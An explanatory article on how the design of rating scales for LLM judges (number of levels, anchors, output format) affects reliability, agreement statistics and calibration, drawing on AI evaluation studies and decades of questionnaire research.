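# Rating-Scale Design for LLM Judges and Its Effect on Reliability and Calibration

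## What a judge's rating scale is and how its quality is measured

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another system's output, such as a chatbot's answer or the transcript of a safety test. Human graders remain the standard, but they are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures, which match strings or count shared words, work poorly on free text. In pointwise scoring, the judge grades each response on its own and usually returns a number. Its rating scale is the set of numbers it may return, together with any explanation of them in the prompt. Much of the evidence on how well judges use such scales comes from student essays, because schools have long graded essays with numbers.

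### One judgement from start to finish

A rubric is the set of written criteria that a judge has to apply. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) had five models (Claude 3.5 Haiku and the full-size and mini versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) grade essays from 1 to 6. The essays came from PERSUADE, a collection of argumentative essays by pupils in grades 6 to 12. In the simplest set-up, a single prompt contains the rubric, the assignment and the essay. The rubric, which stays the same for every essay, consists of the grading instruction and the scale, with a description of each possible score.

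A program sends the filled-in prompt to the judge, which replies with a bare number, a number inside JSON (a format that programs read easily), or several paragraphs of reasoning that contain a number. A parser then finds the number and checks it against the scale. NVIDIA's *Evaluate with LLM-as-a-Judge* describes the same process in a commercial tool, which sends each row of a dataset to the judge and parses the reply into score values that the user has defined. The scores are then averaged over repeated calls on one response, over several judges, or over all the responses of the system under test, and this last average is the one shown in a chart.

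The designer of a rating scale chooses its range, granularity, numeric labels, anchors and output format. The range is the pair of end points. Granularity is the number of distinct levels, though people often confuse it with range. Brazil's school-leaving exam, the ENEM, marks each of five essay competencies from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, which gives six levels. OpenAI's grader for political bias scores replies on five axes from 0 (objective) to 1 (strongly biased), as The Decoder reported. That range could contain two levels or a hundred. The numeric labels are also a choice, since the ENEM's six levels could be numbered 0 to 5. An anchor is a written description or example that defines what a level means, and a scale can have anchors for every level, a few or none. The output format determines whether the judge gives its number before, after or without an explanation.

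A scale also needs a rule for failures, because a judge sometimes declines to answer or returns a value between two levels. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B gave off-scale values for 8.0% of its 8,400 intended scores. The researchers rounded these to the nearest level, with ties going up, and left missing scores missing. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, rounded ties down. Both rules are valid, but they push the average in opposite directions, and a reader who sees only the average cannot tell which was used. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) averages the scores of two judges, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, uses one score alone if the other is missing, and drops the transcript if neither judge gave a score.

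### Scales in use in 2025 and 2026

Petri is an open-source tool for safety testing in which one model, the auditor, stages a conversation with the model under test, and a judge then scores the transcript. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the judge scores up to 38 built-in dimensions, including sycophancy and awareness of being tested, each from 1 to 10 with a written justification. The sample dimensions on Petri's *Scorer* page define only the two ends of the scale. Power-seeking, for instance, runs from 1 (none) to 10 ("active power acquisition attempts"), so the judge has to decide what separates a 4 from a 5. Petri's *Scorers* page doesn't explain why the default maximum is 10, but it warns users who change it that the default prompt and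 dimensions refer to a 1–10 scale.

Bloom, also from Anthropic, measures one behaviour at a time. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, have the judge, Claude Opus 4.1 in their benchmarks, score each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present. The headline figure is then the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. For that figure the ten levels collapse into two. A judge that slips from 6 to 7 changes the result, while one that slips from 1 to 6 does not, which is worth remembering when a later average treats all nine steps as equal. (Bloom can report the average score as well.)

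RAND's scales are shorter, and every level has a description. Besides the 1–6 essay scale, Dev and colleagues used 0–6 for how far an AI agent got in acquiring a DNA sequence through a supplier's interface, and 0–3 for HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. They produced the HarmBench scores by adding the grades of three people, who had each graded every response from 0 to 1. A 2 can therefore mean that two of the three people saw a harmful answer, so it can reflect disagreement between graders as much as severity. Dev and colleagues read the middle values as partial jailbreaks and note that these may be more subjective to grade.

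Papers give little justification for how many levels their scales have. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) give the fullest reasons in *Autorubric*, which describes their software for rubric-based judging. They encourage bounded scales with clear behavioural anchors and exclude continuous scores, which they call a design choice. They cite a 2023 observation that judges scoring directly can give one label most of the time, such as 3 on a 1–5 scale, and return tied whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. Extra levels add nothing if the judge doesn't use them, but the observation was about 2023 models. For checklists, Dev and colleagues use only two levels per item, arguing that a precise, objective criterion is either satisfied or not. Neither work compares scales with different numbers of levels. Recent judges still use the whole-number 1–10 scale, as in *Improving Evaluation Realism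 with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (September 2026).

### Reliability, validity and calibration

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same items agree. Judges have two kinds of reliability, and a judge can do well on one and badly on the other.

Test-retest agreement is how often one judge gives the same item the same score when asked again. A language model picks each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns against skipping the check even then, because rounding inside the hardware and unannounced model updates can still change the answer. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran twelve judges, including GPT-4o,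 Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 9B, five times each at temperature 0, and the lowest agreement between runs was 95.54%. At temperature 1, the share of verdicts that stay the same can fall to 70%, according to earlier studies summarised in *Reliability without Validity* (2026).

How much a score varies across repeated runs depends on the judge model as well as the temperature. Gupta and colleagues had several judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal, and more so on transcripts with higher average scores.

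Agreement between raters compares different judges on the same items. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gives a striking case. Three judges (GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3) scored the same Petri transcripts for the behaviour under test and also for how realistic the scenario was. The measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. On behaviour it came to between 0.63 and 0.75. On realism it was 0.15 at best and −0.04 at worst. So agreement belongs to a judge, a scale and a question taken together, and a good figure for one dimension tells you little about the next. (Alpha also falls when nearly all the items deserve the same score, so the realism figures may partly reflect transcripts that hardly differed.)

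When most people call a judge good, they mean that its scores agree with those of humans. On 40 transcripts that the Bloom team labelled by hand, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gupta and colleagues point out that they had refined their prompts on these models' mistakes, which probably inflates both correlations. Agreement with humans is the usual evidence for validity, meaning that the score tracks the quality it is supposed to measure.

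Calibration is a narrower measure of how closely a given judge score matches the human score, or event rate, that it is taken to mean. If people would give an average score of 5 to the transcripts that a judge scored 7, the judge is miscalibrated at 7, even if it ranks the transcripts well. Bloom counts every score of 7 or higher, so Gupta and colleagues cared mostly about calibration at the extremes. They sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10), and found that Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends both validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample and checking the grader's bias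 and calibration.

### The measures, with one example worked through

Suppose humans rate four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a 1–5 scale, and the judge rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each of the judge's ratings is one level too high. How good is the judge?

The Pearson correlation is 1, the maximum, because correlation measures only whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line. It ignores any constant offset and any stretching or squeezing of the scale. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a correlation of at least 0.80 as a first filter for judges, then applies a second test based on exact categories. Our judge would pass the filter but fail the second test because its exact agreement is 0.

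The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, in its absolute-agreement form penalises constant offsets as well as noise. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, who compared judges and humans on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales, prefer it to correlation for that reason. For $n$ items and $k$ raters, the version for a single rater is

$$\mathrm{ICC}(A,1)=\frac{n\,(MS_I-MS_E)}{n\,MS_I+k\,MS_R+(nk-n-k)\,MS_E}$$

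where $MS_I$, $MS_R$ and $MS_E$ are mean squares: the variation between items, between raters, and whatever is left over. In the example the item averages are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, around an overall mean of 3. The item sum of squares is $2\times(2.25+0.25+0.25+2.25)=10$, and dividing by three degrees of freedom gives $MS_I=3.33$. The rater averages are 2.5 and 3.5, so $MS_R=4\times(0.25+0.25)=2$. The two raters differ by the constant one level and by nothing else, so $MS_E=0$. With $n=4$ and $k=2$, the result is $13.33/(13.33+4)$, or about 0.77.

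A second formula, ICC(A,k), gives the reliability of the average of all $k$ raters' scores, and here it is 0.87. Papers report both versions, so it helps to check which one a high figure refers to.

ICC merges offset and noise into one number. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini scoring the same responses 50 times, and 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini. The example above also has an ICC of 0.77, but its error is a fixed one level, which can be removed by subtraction but not by averaging. GPT-4.1-mini's scores vary randomly between calls, and averaging reduces that variation. ICC also depends on how different the items are. If the humans had given 0, 3, 6 and 9 on a 0–10 scale and the judge 1, 4, 7 and 10, the error would still be one level on every item, but the ICC would be 0.97.

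Kappa measures agreement beyond what two raters would reach by chance, and weighted kappa adds larger penalties for larger disagreements:

$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of items that the human put at level $i$ and the judge at level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two had scored independently but used each level as often as they did. The weight $w_{ij}$ is usually $|i-j|$ (linear) or $(i-j)^2$ (quadratic). With quadratic weights, the average observed penalty in the example is 1 and the expected one is 3.5, so kappa is 0.71. With linear weights, kappa is 0.33. Without weights, every disagreement counts the same and kappa is −0.23. All three values come from the same eight numbers, so a kappa reported without its weighting scheme is close to meaningless.

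An offset between judge and human scores affects weighted kappa, but kappa does not show the offset's direction or size. Among Sunkavalli's essay judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-32B had nearly the same quadratic kappa against human scores, 0.25 and 0.24, but one scored 189 points below the humans on a 1,000-point scale and the other 55 below. Quadratic weights also penalize near misses only lightly. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash score chatbot replies on four graded criteria, it matched the reference level only 38–58% of the time but was within one level 85–93% of the time, and its quadratic kappa reached 0.72 for naturalness, one of the four criteria.

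The last measure is the easiest to picture. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the human one, and the normalised version divides this by the scale's range $R$, so that scales of different lengths become comparable:

$$\mathrm{nMAE}=\frac{1}{R}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|y_i^{\text{judge}}-y_i^{\text{human}}\right|$$

The generous judge has a mean absolute error of 1, which is an nMAE of 0.25 on a 1–5 scale. Multiplying a published nMAE by the scale's range (its highest score minus its lowest) gives the average error in levels. GPT-4o's nMAE of 0.119 on RAND's 1–6 essay scale is therefore an average miss of about 0.6 of a level.

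nMAE ignores the sign of each error, so it cannot distinguish a generous judge from a harsh one. Adding a second judge that answers 3 to everything reveals a worse problem.

| Measure (humans: 1, 2, 3, 4) | Judge gives 2, 3, 4, 5 | Judge gives 3, 3, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1 | undefined |
| Exact agreement | 0% | 25% |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 1 |
| nMAE on a 1–5 scale | 0.25 | 0.25 |
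| Kappa, unweighted | −0.23 | 0 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.71 | 0 |
| ICC(A,1) | 0.77 | 0 |

The second judge's scores carry no information about the responses, yet it ties with a judge that ranks them perfectly on mean absolute error and beats it on exact agreement. A milder form of this happens with real data whenever the humans' scores bunch together. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of six judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B) and compared them with those of twelve graduate students on the 0–5 scale. On open-ended chatbot answers from MT-Bench, the nMAE was 0.085 but the ICC was only 0.52. On ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements, the nMAE was higher, at 0.130, but so was the ICC, at 0.86. An evaluator who reported only nMAE would have trusted the judges more on MT-Bench, where they were worse at telling the items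 apart. Li and colleagues recommend reporting both measures, which seems right. The mean signed difference is also easy to compute, and it gives the direction of the error, which none of the measures in the table does.

### Why a reliable judge can still be wrong

Reliability measures whether a judge agrees with itself or with other judges, so it can't show whether the scores are correct. A judge that graded essays by counting words would give the same scores every time and agree perfectly with another judge that did the same. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) reports high agreement among repeated calls to three GPT variants and Gemini 3 Flash Preview at temperature 1, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.886 to 0.969 (a measure of agreement among several raters). The paper attributes this to scoring patterns that are stable whether or not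 they are correct.

The clearest measurements come from Sunkavalli, who had twelve judges (six Claude models, three Amazon Nova models, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B) each score 977 ENEM essays three times at temperature 0.7. One can treat each score as the sum of the essay's quality, the judge's general offset, its additional offset on that particular essay, and the noise of that one call. Averaging repeated calls reduces only the noise, which accounted for 7.8% of the variance in scores. The judges' general offsets accounted for 16.7% and their essay-specific offsets for another 14.3%.

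A single call to Claude Sonnet 4.6 was enough to pass Sunkavalli's threshold for a dependable score, yet it had the largest typical error against the human scores of all twelve judges, 243 points out of 1,000. The judges' average offsets ranged from 30 points above the human scores (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 below (Sonnet 4.6). Every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so the judges would have seemed almost interchangeable to anyone choosing by correlation.

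The human reference here is not ideal. The ENEM scores come from essay-correction websites that do not identify their graders, so "too harsh" has to mean harsher than those sites. The spread between judges does not depend on the reference, however, and a second set of essays, in English, came with two trained raters for each essay. Those two differed in average score by about 1% of the range, against a spread of 15–33% across eleven of the judges. (That sets the extremes of eleven against a single pair, which exaggerates the contrast. Sunkavalli's matched comparison still makes the judges' offsets 8 to 15 times as variable as the trained raters'.)

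How much an offset matters depends on how the scores are used. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of the essays in the set passed under the human reference but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. When two systems are compared, an offset may do no harm, since it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. For this reason, Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises looking at differences between Petri runs rather than the absolute 1–10 scores, and keeping the rubric the same for both runs.

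The offset cancels only if it is the same all along the scale. On the ENEM essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points higher than the humans did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Sunkavalli cautions that errors in the human scores would produce some of that pattern on their own. He therefore checked it on the English essays, sorting them by one human rater's scores and measuring the judges' offset from the other's. The pattern held on two of the four essay sets, disappeared on a third, and reversed on the fourth.

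## How the number of levels trades detail against noise

Each extra level lets a judge record a finer difference between responses, but the judge's error limits how fine a difference is worth recording. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of that limit and is fairly consistent with a century of research on people filling in questionnaires. It also explains why agreement figures are hard to compare between scales with different numbers of levels.

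### The cost of rounding

Suppose the true quality of a set of responses falls evenly between 0 and 1. A judge that makes no mistakes sorts them into $K$ levels of equal width, and each level stands for the midpoint of its band. A band is $1/K$ wide, so the rounding error can be anything from $-1/(2K)$ to $1/(2K)$, with equal probability. The variance of an even spread is its width squared divided by 12, which gives

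$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{rounding error})=\frac{1}{12K^2}$$

True quality is spread uniformly over a range of width 1, so its variance is 1/12. Rounding to $K$ levels removes $1/K^2$ of that variance, which is 25% at two levels, 4% at five and 1% at ten.

Real judges do make mistakes. Give this one random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a tenth of the scale's range, which means a variance of 0.01. The two variances roughly add up. (Only roughly, because the noise acts before the rounding and cannot push a score past the end of the scale.)

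| Levels | True variance lost to rounding | Rounding variance | Rounding plus noise | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.0208 | 0.0308 | 0.176 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.0093 | 0.0193 | 0.139 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.0033 | 0.0133 | 0.115 |
| 7 | 2% | 0.0017 | 0.0117 | 0.108 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.0008 | 0.0108 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.00001 | 0.0100 | 0.100 |

With three levels, rounding and noise contribute about equally to the error variance. With ten, each level is 0.1 wide, the same as the standard deviation of the noise, and rounding adds only a twelfth to the error variance. Going from ten levels to 100 reduces the typical error from 0.104 to 0.100. A noisier judge reaches this point with fewer levels: when the noise is 0.2, each level of a five-level scale is already as wide as the noise. But when the noise is 0.03, rounding to ten levels would nearly double the error variance,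 so a longer scale would be worthwhile.

Variation between repeated calls understates a judge's noise because it leaves out the judge's stable errors on particular responses. On Sunkavalli's essays, those errors had nearly twice the variance of the noise between calls, and they blur fine levels just as that noise does. Error against a human reference is a better measure, though it includes the humans' own errors. GPT-4o's average error on RAND's essays was 0.119 of the range, which suggests that 0.1 is at least the right order of magnitude.

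### Agreement falls or rises with K when the judging stays the same

Two raters who pick levels at random on a $K$-level scale, using each level equally often, give the same score with probability $1/K$. This is 50% on two levels, 20% on five and 10% on ten. If both raters favour some levels in the same proportions, the probability is $\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of scores at level $k$. This sum is never below $1/K$.

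Raters who know what they are doing also agree less often on longer scales. Take two judges whose scores before rounding are the true quality plus independent noise of 0.1, and round both to the nearest level. Only the number of levels changes from row to row:

| Levels | Exact agreement, random raters | Exact agreement, the two judges | Kappa, unweighted | Kappa, quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
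| 2 | 50% | 89% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 20% | 58% | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 10% | 33% | 0.26 | 0.89 |

The ten-level scale looks very poor on exact agreement and unweighted kappa, but slightly better than the other scales on quadratic kappa and the absolute-agreement ICC, which are nearly equal when there are many items. Correcting for chance does not remove the dependence on the number of levels, $K$, because the correction accounts for random raters, whereas most real disagreements are near misses across a boundary between levels. Adding levels adds boundaries, from one with two levels to four with five.

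In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) put the same request to 25 judges twice. On yes-or-no questions about factual accuracy, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 each repeated their verdict about 91% of the time. On a 1–5 rating of how coherent a summary was, both did so 67% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 99% and 92%. The tasks differ, so the number of levels can't explain the whole drop. But they also regrouped the five levels of the summary ratings into two, which cut the measured instability by 59%, so much of the apparent instability came from the scale. Regrouping leaves one boundary between levels instead of four, which would predict a cut of about three quarters if the summaries were evenly spread. Even after regrouping, the summary task remained the least stable of the four they tested.

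The same caution applies to the test that led *PersistBench* (2026) to choose a five-level scale. Three judges (DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5-Air and Grok-4-Fast) scored 30 samples on scales of 5 to 10 levels. All three agreed exactly on 12 samples (40%) with five levels and on 4 (13.3%) with ten. Three judges scoring at random would all agree on 4% and 1% of samples, so relative to chance the ten-level scale did no worse. The spread of the judges' scores, normalised for the length of the scale, rose from 0.073 with five levels to 0.088 with ten. This slightly favours five levels, but the evidence comes from very few samples and is much weaker than the fall in exact agreement suggests.

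An influential simulation, *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories* by Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, instead let the raters improve as the scale grew. It fixed how often two simulated raters agreed exactly, for example on 60% of 200 cases, and raised the number of levels from 2 to 100. With 10,000 runs per condition, the ICC rose quickly up to seven levels and then flattened out, at 0.54 for seven and 0.59 for a hundred. Correcting 60% agreement for chance agreement of $1/K$ gives 0.53 and 0.60, so the chance correction accounts for almost all of the rise. Raters who agree exactly 60% of the time on a hundred levels are also far more precise than raters who do so on seven, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when the same raters get a longer scale.

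How widely the items spread across the levels matters as much as $K$. Suppose two raters each give a 5 to 90% of the items and a 4 to the rest. They would agree on 82% of the items by chance, so an observed agreement of 85% yields an unweighted kappa of 0.17. If they had used all five levels evenly, 85% agreement would yield a kappa of 0.81. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) has two annotators rate legal issues extracted from court judgments. On two dimensions where the ratings varied, quadratic kappa was 0.48 and 0.74. On most of the others, both annotators gave nearly everything a 4 or 5, so kappa mainly reflected how rare disagreements were.

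Estimating chance agreement from the number of available labels can give a figure that is far too low. On MT-Bench comparisons with three possible verdicts, *Reliability without Validity* reports exact agreement of 80–85% and a kappa near 0.48. The paper puts chance agreement at about a third, but that would make kappa 0.70 or more. A kappa of 0.48 requires chance agreement of 62–71%, which means that the judges or the reference used some verdicts much more than others. Comparing two scales by their published kappas is risky. It is safer to score the same items on both scales, regroup the longer scale into the levels of the shorter one, and then compute agreement.

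### Ties, and how averaging undoes them

Two responses tie when they get the same score. Ties matter most when a program uses the scores to pick a winner, because it then has to choose among the tied responses at random. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) measured ties by having three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) score 15,406 chatbot responses to 4,000 prompts. Each judge scored every response on an accept/reject scale, a 1–5 scale and a 0–100 scale.

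| Scale | Two random responses tie | Effective number of levels | Top score tied within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
| 1–5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0–100 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |

The effective number of levels is one divided by the probability of a tie. It is the length of a scale that would produce ties at the same rate if the judge used every level equally. By this measure, the 0–100 scale has about two to three times as many levels as a 1–5 scale, rather than the twenty times its length implies, because the judges put most of their scores on multiples of five. The last column covers groups of about four responses to one prompt. All three judges ran at temperature 0; averaging repeated samples at a higher temperature would break many of these ties.

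Responses to the same prompt are often so similar that even a scale with many levels fails to separate them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used GPT-5 to score groups of four candidate responses from 0 to 100. Two candidates for the same prompt tied 67% of the time, and in 99% of the groups at least two candidates shared the top score. GPT-5 could still tell many of them apart. On 7,000 pairs, it almost always chose one response when shown both and asked which was better, and these comparisons recovered information that the separate scores had lost.

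A judge can look accurate or inaccurate depending on how a researcher counts ties. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges scored each response in a pair from 1 to 5, and GPT-4's preferences served as the reference. The judge based on Llama 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as correct raises the figure to 92.6%, so more than two pairs in five were ties. The figures for InternLM2.5 20B were 16.9% and 85.9%.

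Rank correlations can also hide the problem. Kendall's tau starts with the number of pairs that the judge and the reference put in the same order and subtracts the number they put in opposite orders. Tau-a divides the result by the number of all pairs, while tau-b uses a smaller divisor when there are ties. Suppose the reference order is a, b, c, and a judge accepts a and b but rejects c. Tau-a is 0.67 and tau-b is 0.82, yet a program choosing the top response picks response a only half the time. Tau-a is therefore the better measure when the judge is used to choose among responses. Gondara and colleagues found that DeepSeek's accept-or-reject verdicts had the best tau-b of any format they tried, 0.55, but the worst tau-a, 0.22. Its 0–100 scores had a slightly lower tau-b, 0.52, and the best tau-a, 0.38.

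It is less clear whether the ties hurt models trained on the selected data. Gondara and colleagues used DeepSeek's scores to select training data and fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on each selection. Models trained on the accept-or-reject selections tended to do slightly worse than those trained on the 1–5 or 0–100 selections, but no difference between formats held up under more than one of the four judges used for the final comparison. The experiment could not reliably detect differences in win rate smaller than 3 to 5 percentage points.

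When the aim is to compare two systems over many prompts, ties on single items matter much less. Suppose every response from system B is better than the matching one from system A by 0.04 of the range, which is a fifth of a level on a five-level scale. With a judge free of noise, the two tie on about four prompts out of five. On the fifth, A's response was already close to the top of its level and B's falls into the next one, which is worth 0.2. The average gain is a fifth of 0.2, or 0.04, exactly the true difference. (Responses already at the top level have nowhere to go, so a scale with a crowded top will understate the gain.)

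Judge noise further reduces the coarse scale's disadvantage. With noise of 0.1 in each score, measuring that difference with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 200 prompts on an infinitely fine scale. Rounding raises this to about 217 prompts on ten levels and 267 on five.

Averaging can reveal differences smaller than one level only if the responses sit at different points within their levels or the scores contain some noise. If one system's transcripts all deserve 1.1 on a 1–10 scale and another's all deserve 1.4, a judge with no noise gives both an average of 1.0, however many transcripts it scores. A little noise would occasionally push the 1.4s up to 2 and reveal the difference. Safety tests where bad behaviour is rare can come close to this.

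In *Suppose We Measured Height With Rating Scales Instead of Rulers*, Robyn Dawes describes how staff of a university psychology department rated one another's height on five rating scales of the kind common in social psychology. The averaged ratings estimated real height very well, and a weighted combination of all five scales correlated 0.98 with height in inches. The raters' errors presumably differed enough to cancel. Averaging helps less when judges make the same mistakes, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the correlation between judges' errors affected a majority vote more than the number of votes did.

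### Where reliability stops improving for people

Psychologists have argued about the best number of response options since at least 1924, when Percival Symonds recommended seven. Later studies recommended anything from two to more than twenty. The most cited experiment is in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000). In it, 149 people, most of them students, rated five aspects of the service at a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person used eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 levels and one with 101, and 129 of them repeated the ratings one to three weeks later.

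| Levels | Test-retest correlation |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0.86–0.89 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.91–0.92 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.93–0.94 |
| 11 | 0.92 |
| 101 | 0.90 |

Preston and Colman recommend 7, 9 or 10 levels and find less justification for the popular five, but their data support five better than this suggests. Two and three levels were significantly less reliable than six to ten, but five did not differ significantly from any other number. To check validity, they correlated scores on each scale with an overall 0–100 rating of the service. The correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.89, with no significant differences. The drop in reliability at 101 levels was significant compared with eight and nine, but the format may be responsible, because respondents had to write down a number on that scale and circled one on the others.

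Later work puts the plateau slightly lower. Simms and colleagues (2019), in *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?*, gave a 44-item personality questionnaire to more than 1,300 people and found no benefit from using more than six options, even with a continuous slider. Each group answered with two neighbouring scale lengths, such as two and three options, according to the University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019). Simms prefers an even number of options because some people choose the middle one when they are unsure or can't be bothered, which adds noise. Rakhshani, Donnellan and colleagues (2024), in *Brief Report*, tested a newer version of the questionnaire on samples of 893 and 1,213 people. The usual reliability coefficient, alpha, was lower with fewer options, but the difference disappeared with a version of alpha designed for ordered categories. This suggests that respondents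 were just as consistent with fewer options, but the shorter scale recorded less of that consistency.

In simulations, the benefit of adding options levels off at about the same point. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories*, simulated answers to 30 related questions with two to nine options and samples of 50 to 500. Reliability and validity rose with every added option, but very little after seven, and they recommend four to seven. Bandalos and Enders, in *The Effects of Nonnormality and Number of Response Categories on Reliability*, found that the gains peaked at five or seven. The rounding formula predicts roughly this pattern, since at seven levels only 2% of the true variance is left to recover.

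A simulated respondent never gets confused, though, so these studies cannot show that long scales do harm. *Response Options*, an overview of the experiments on people, leaves simulations out for that reason. Lozano and colleagues warn that offering more options than people can tell apart may introduce new errors, but they did not test this in their simulation. Lewis and Sauro, in *Do Too Many Response Options Confuse People?*, think the danger is mostly folklore. They blame confusion on verbal labels that are nearly identical, such as "often" and "fairly often". They also cite the psychometrician Jum Nunnally, who argued that more levels increase random error but increase the variance due to real differences faster, so reliability keeps rising, though ever more slowly. Preston and Colman's dip at 101 levels is evidence against this, but not strong evidence, because the format also changed.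 Overall, there is good evidence that the gains in reliability shrink as levels are added, but not that reliability eventually falls.

The number of options can also shift the average, which is a matter of calibration. In John Dawes's 2008 study, *Do Data Characteristics Change According to the Number of Scale Points Used?*, three groups of 300, 250 and 185 people answered eight questions by telephone on five-, seven- or ten-point scales. After he converted the answers to a common ten-point scale, the five- and seven-point averages matched, while the ten-point average was 0.3 lower. The spread and shape of the answers hardly differed. The study is often cited as evidence on which scale is more consistent, but it can't settle that question because Dawes did not measure reliability. According to Lewis and Sauro, his respondents used an average of 2.9 different values on the five-point scale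 and only 4.0 on the ten-point one.

### Why a model grading text may differ

The rounding arithmetic applies to any rater, but the human plateau also reflects limits that may be specific to people. Preston and Colman connect their result to George Miller's estimate that people can distinguish about seven items, plus or minus two. An LLM judge has the whole scale in its prompt on every call, and boredom doesn't affect its answers by the eleventh set of questions. It also can't remember last week's answer, which helps people look consistent on a retest. It may have other limits, such as the preference for multiples of five, that questionnaire studies of people would not reveal.

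The tasks also differ. Someone who rates their own personality or their last restaurant meal is the only authority on the answer, so a researcher can check little besides reliability. A judge applies someone else's criteria to a text, and other raters can read the same text and disagree. Personality questionnaires also add up many answers into one score per person, which hides the detail lost to coarse levels, as averaging over prompts does. A judge usually gives each response only one number per criterion. Results from a 44-item questionnaire therefore probably make short scales look safer than they are for picking the best of four responses.

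The closest human comparison is people rating computer-generated text. According to earlier studies cited by Li and colleagues, these raters tend to agree better on fine-grained or continuous scales than on coarse ones. For LLM judges, the effect of granularity may also depend on the model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared eight judges, ranging from Qwen3-1.7B to recent MiniMax models, and found that the stronger judges were less sensitive to the scale's granularity.

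## How language models use the numbers on a scale

A judge writes its score as text. To produce the number, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or short string of digits) and then picks one. Those probabilities depend on the response under review and also on which numbers the model learned to expect in such places. If marks of 85 are more common than marks of 83 in the text it learned from, a judge may write 85 for any response of about that quality. A 100-point scale can therefore have far fewer levels in practice. For example, the 0–100 scores from Gondara and colleagues' judges produced ties at the rate expected of a scale with seven to ten levels.

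### Round numbers and unused range

Early LLM judges favoured certain numbers on a scale. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rate machine-written summaries of news articles from 1 to 100, and counted how often each number appeared in 64,000 scores. Scores of 90 and 95 were far more common than neighbours such as 92, and other peaks appeared at 60, 70, 75, 80 and 85. Most scores fell between 70 and 100, and the judges left 1 to 60 almost unused. Stureborg and colleagues point out that academic grading also largely ignores 1 to 60.

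Clustering on round numbers and leaving part of the range empty are separate faults. The quality of the summaries may explain some of the empty range, since human experts rated most of the same summaries 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency with the article. But it can't explain why 92 was rare and 90 was common.

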